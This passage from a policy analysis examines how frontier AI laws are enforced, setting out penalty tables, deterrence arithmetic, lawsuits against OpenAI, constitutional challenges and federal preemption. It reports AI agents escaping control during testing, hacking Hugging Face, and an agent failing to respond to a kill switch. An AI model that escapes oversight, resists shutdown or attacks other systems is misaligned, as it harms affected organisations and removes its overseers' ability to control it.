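No one seems to have good measurements of how many releases such rules prevent. Researchers could compare the size and openness of new models on each side of a legal threshold, much as Aghion and colleagues compared French firms, but only a few developers train models near the threshold of 10^26 operations. Researchers would also have to separate the law's effect from commercial decisions to keep a valuable model private.

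The cost to innovation consists of the harmless and useful models that developers hold back because the assessment process is too slow, expensive or uncertain. It does not include models withheld because an assessor found that they give serious help with biological weapons, since the assessment is meant to prevent those releases.

### When outside checks might pay for themselves

Supporters argue that audits could also help the industry grow. Brundage and colleagues think hospitals, governments and other cautious customers would use frontier AI more confidently if independent experts had verified developers' claims. Insurers and investors could use the same findings. The argument is plausible because customers cannot inspect a developer's safeguards themselves, but the paper doesn't measure any increase in sales. Several of its authors work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems.

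Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley gives the argument some support. GAO reviewed several studies of newly listed companies that were eligible for lighter disclosure and did not need the auditor's report on controls. Investors faced more uncertainty about these companies and paid less for their shares at the initial public offering. The lighter rules therefore saved the companies compliance costs but made raising money more expensive. However, the exemptions changed several rules at once, so the studies cannot isolate the value of the auditor's report.

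That report can also give false confidence. In another study that GAO cites, 66% of companies whose financial statements later proved unreliable had received a favorable opinion on their controls by the time of the error. Customers who relied on AI audits of similar quality might adopt unsafe systems sooner.

Outside checks could also save money by keeping a government from halting a model that customers already depend on. The Institute for Law and AI cites the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models as a reason for Congress to create a proper framework. One case cannot show how often governments will issue such orders, or whether an earlier assessment would have satisfied the officials who issued this one.

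We can still calculate how much an audit would have to reduce the risk of a halt to pay for itself. If an 18-day halt cost the large company in the example 10% of its revenue for that period, or about $335 million, a $5 million audit would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such a halt by 1.5 percentage points. But if the audit also delayed one release by a month, at a cost of $570 million, the company would lose money even if the audit were certain to prevent a halt that year. The public might still gain from avoiding the harm that would have led to the halt, but the company would have a strong financial reason to oppose the audit.

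## Enforcing the duties

A month's delay to one release could cost a company of Anthropic's size about $570 million in revenue. If the company broke the frontier AI law of California, New York or Illinois to avoid that delay, it would face a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation.

### Who can punish a violation

The three state laws penalize large developers for the same four failures: not publishing or filing a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following their own frameworks. These provisions are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text. The Illinois text also penalizes missing the yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*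 (2026) confirms the penalty amounts enacted in Illinois.

| Measure | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
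| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), disclosure and compliance audits | US Attorney General and participating state ones | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
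| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nobody | None |

Lawmakers greatly reduced the state penalties during negotiations. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. New York's original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

Smaller developers face no penalty under these sections. A start-up below SB 53's revenue threshold could therefore fail to report a critical safety incident without risking the $1 million fine. A drafter who wants start-ups to report incidents should include at least a small penalty for those that don't.

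The White House Accord, signed by President Trump and the leaders of six companies on 29 September 2026, has no legal penalties. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the companies as OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google, and quotes the accord's description of itself as a "statement of principles". The companies promised "robust internal controls" and, as the Associated Press reported at the time, an external auditor and a board committee.

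The accord may still have some effect. OpenAI linked its embedded-evaluator program to it, and a company that falsely told customers it had met a specific promise could be sued for deception. But a promise of "robust internal controls" is probably too vague to support such a lawsuit.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual test in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If a company cares only about money, a rule deters it when

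chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a company of Anthropic's size, with $68 billion in yearly revenue, has promised to run a safety test that would delay a new model by a month. Skipping the test brings in an extra $570 million, half of it profit, so the company gains $285 million by breaking its promise. The table treats this as one violation lasting 30 days.

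| Type of penalty | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $1 million | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| $1 million a day | $30 million | Cannot deter |
| 3% of turnover | $2.04 billion | 14% |

With a fixed fine, the Attorney General would have to prove 285 separate violations to take away the profit. SB 53's penalty section does not specify how to count violations, so the company and the state could argue for years about whether skipping one test is one violation or many.

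For Quillon, the start-up with $500 million in revenue, the same month would bring in about $2.1 million in profit. A $1 million fine comes much closer to deterring Quillon than the large company. A fine of 3% of revenue would deter both companies at about the same chance of being caught, because the gain and the fine both grow with revenue.

These figures are maximums, which regulators rarely impose. If they usually fined companies a tenth of what the law allowed, the large company would pay $204 million and still gain more than it paid. Setting the maximum as a share of turnover is the better design, but it works only if regulators are willing to impose a large part of that maximum.

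The Illinois audit penalty may also be too low. If an audit costs $5 million, a company that skips it saves $4 million after paying the first fine and $2 million after paying each later one, even if the state catches it every year. The fine would deter companies from skipping a basic audit that cost well under $1 million, because the state would quickly notice the missing report.

Even a penalty of $20 million a day may not be enough to enforce a shutdown order. The large company takes in about $186 million a day. If half of that came from the model the government wanted to stop, defying the order would bring in $93 million a day, less the cost of running the model. Under the U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security can refer a violation to the U.S. Attorney General, who can go to court. A judge could then order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refused.

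### Reputation, injunctions, private suits and personal liability

A company risks losing sales as well as paying fines. If a scandal cut the large company's sales by 1% for a year, the company would lose $680 million in revenue. But customers can react only to violations they hear about, and the states keep incident reports confidential.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can cost a company more than any of these fines because it can delay a release. It can also impose duties that the legislature never enacted. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. If he succeeded, OpenAI would in effect have to be audited in a state with no frontier audit law.

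New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits for violations of their acts. In California, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but the law doesn't expressly bar private suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A customer who lost money might therefore try to base a claim under another law on a violation of SB 53, though a court could well reject it. SB 53 does let employees covered by its whistleblower rules sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees.

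People can also sue over the harm itself. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These suits could cost the company far more than a regulatory fine, but only if the victims prove that it was responsible.

Personal liability affects executives who might otherwise treat a fine as a business expense. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users. None of the three state frontier laws sets a penalty for individual executives. The FRONTIER Act would make willful violations of its emergency-order rules a crime, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). That would make defying an order much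 less attractive to whoever decides whether to comply.

### How violations come to light

Some violations are much easier to detect than others. Anyone can see that a developer has not published a framework, but usually only employees know if it skipped a test it promised in one. Illinois requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and lets those employees report violations through the Attorney General's existing hotline for workplace complaints.

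Incident reports depend on the company's honesty. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the public report incidents too, so a hacked company could tell the government before the developer did.

Audits make hidden violations easier to find, so a smaller fine can deter them. If a yearly audit raised the chance of finding a skipped test from 10% to 60%, the fine needed to deter the $285 million violation would fall from $2.85 billion to $475 million. Adding audits to a disclosure law without raising its $1 million fines would still leave the violation profitable.

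The shutdown duty differs from the others because a company may not know that its switch is defective. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond when the company activated a kill switch during training. A drill can reveal such a failure before an emergency.

A penalty can also discourage companies from looking for violations. The Kill Switch Act partly avoids this by requiring Homeland Security to consider whether the company reported the violation voluntarily and tried in good faith to comply. It also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days. The penalty sections in the three state laws mention only the severity of the violation, so drafters could improve them by adding a fixed discount for prompt self-reporting.

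### Enforcement so far

The most important case is California's suit against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Reuters describes it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. California brings two claims and does not seek a penalty under SB 53 in either.

California's first claim against OpenAI, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking an injunction, up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

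The total penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the $2,500 fine for each one. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each Californian who saw a misleading promise, and a million had seen one, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after a judge had counted individual marketing communications as violations. That precedent exposes OpenAI to larger penalties than the $2,500 figure suggests.

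The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal theory about conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, because Bonta has to connect incidents inside particular computer systems to harm to the wider public.

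The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that California's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and published detailed reports. No court has tested either account, but the dispute shows why a frontier AI law should set a deadline for producing internal records and a daily penalty for missing it.

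Other officials have opened inquiries but have not yet taken the companies to court over the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of attorneys general who want OpenAI to explain the attack. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC's main consumer protection power covers unfair or deceptive practices, so any case it brought would probably resemble California's first claim.

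The European Commission can begin by formally requesting information from the developer of a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 101 lets it fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer without first proving that the model is dangerous. It can also demand access to the model and evaluate it. The Commission does not appear to have fined any such developer under these powers yet.

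Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian article citing MediaPost, reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to pause further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems. Such a pause would go much further than a court order requiring one company to fix its testing.

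### Whether disclosure duties compel speech

A developer could challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally allow the government to make companies disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their products. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

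The same court's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a few weeks earlier, may be a greater threat to SB 53. The law in that case required online companies to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court found that the requirement probably compelled speech, even though the assessments went to the state confidentially. SB 53 similarly requires developers to assess risks and send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

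California can reasonably answer that a developer's account of how it tests whether its model can help with biological weapons is much closer to ordinary product safety information than to a definition of hate speech. SB 53 also lets the company choose its own thresholds and doesn't require it to endorse a political view. But a company could argue that whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all is a matter of opinion.

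A later dispute over climate disclosure is consistent with both arguments. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked, pending appeal, a California law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but refused to block another requiring them to report their emissions. The court did not explain the difference in its short order. No court appears to have applied these cases to SB 53 yet.

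Drafters can reduce the risk of a compelled-speech challenge by asking mainly for facts, such as which tests the company ran, when, with what results and against what threshold. They should put any duty to give a judgment about risk in a separate clause, so that a court could strike down that clause and leave the rest. A duty to be able to stop a model is much less vulnerable to such a challenge because it regulates conduct.

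### Due process for shutdown orders

A company can challenge a shutdown order by arguing that the government took away its business without due process, which normally means notice and a fair hearing. In an emergency, courts allow officials to act before a hearing if one follows promptly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing.

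The Kill Switch Act gives companies weaker protections, since the Secretary can reject a company's objection by not responding and a shutdown order never expires. The bill guarantees a hearing before a fine, but not before or soon after a shutdown, and it sets no deadline for the appeals court to decide.

The possible fines make this worse, because a company that defied an order for 60 days while it fought in court could owe $1.2 billion if it lost. The Supreme Court has recognized since *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties can be severe enough to unconstitutionally deter companies from challenging a law. The government could reply that the company could have obeyed the order while suing, which is a good answer unless the shutdown would ruin the company.

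The FRONTIER Act is legally safer because the Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing. Letting a judge review provisional orders early would make them more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could end the duties a state imposes even if they survive every other challenge. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the US Attorney General to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money from a federal broadband program. The order repeals no state law, because a president cannot do that alone. Federal law displaces state law when Congress passes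 a statute or an agency acts under power that Congress has given it.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

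Federal pressure can change or block state AI laws without a court victory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on notices. Utah lawmakers considered a bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader to oppose the bill, and it died there after clearing a House committee without dissent.

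Congress has the clearest power to preempt state AI laws, and its proposals have changed quickly. A draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson of the advocacy group ARI objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum.

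The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this would affect existing laws. The list does not include shutdown, so a state might still be able to require a shutdown capability. The bill also preserves generally applicable laws, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue.

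On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised approach that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

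Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, so a federal floor has a better chance than before, but a Trump veto could still stop it. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

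A floor would also need a rule for deciding which law is more protective. Suppose California required incident reports within 48 hours, as its advisers recommend, but only for incidents that injured someone. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, and suppose its final version covered harmless escapes too. A court comparing the two laws as a whole might find California's weaker and displace the shorter deadline. Congress could avoid this by requiring courts to compare each duty separately, giving developers 48 hours to report an injury and 72 hours to report a harmless escape.
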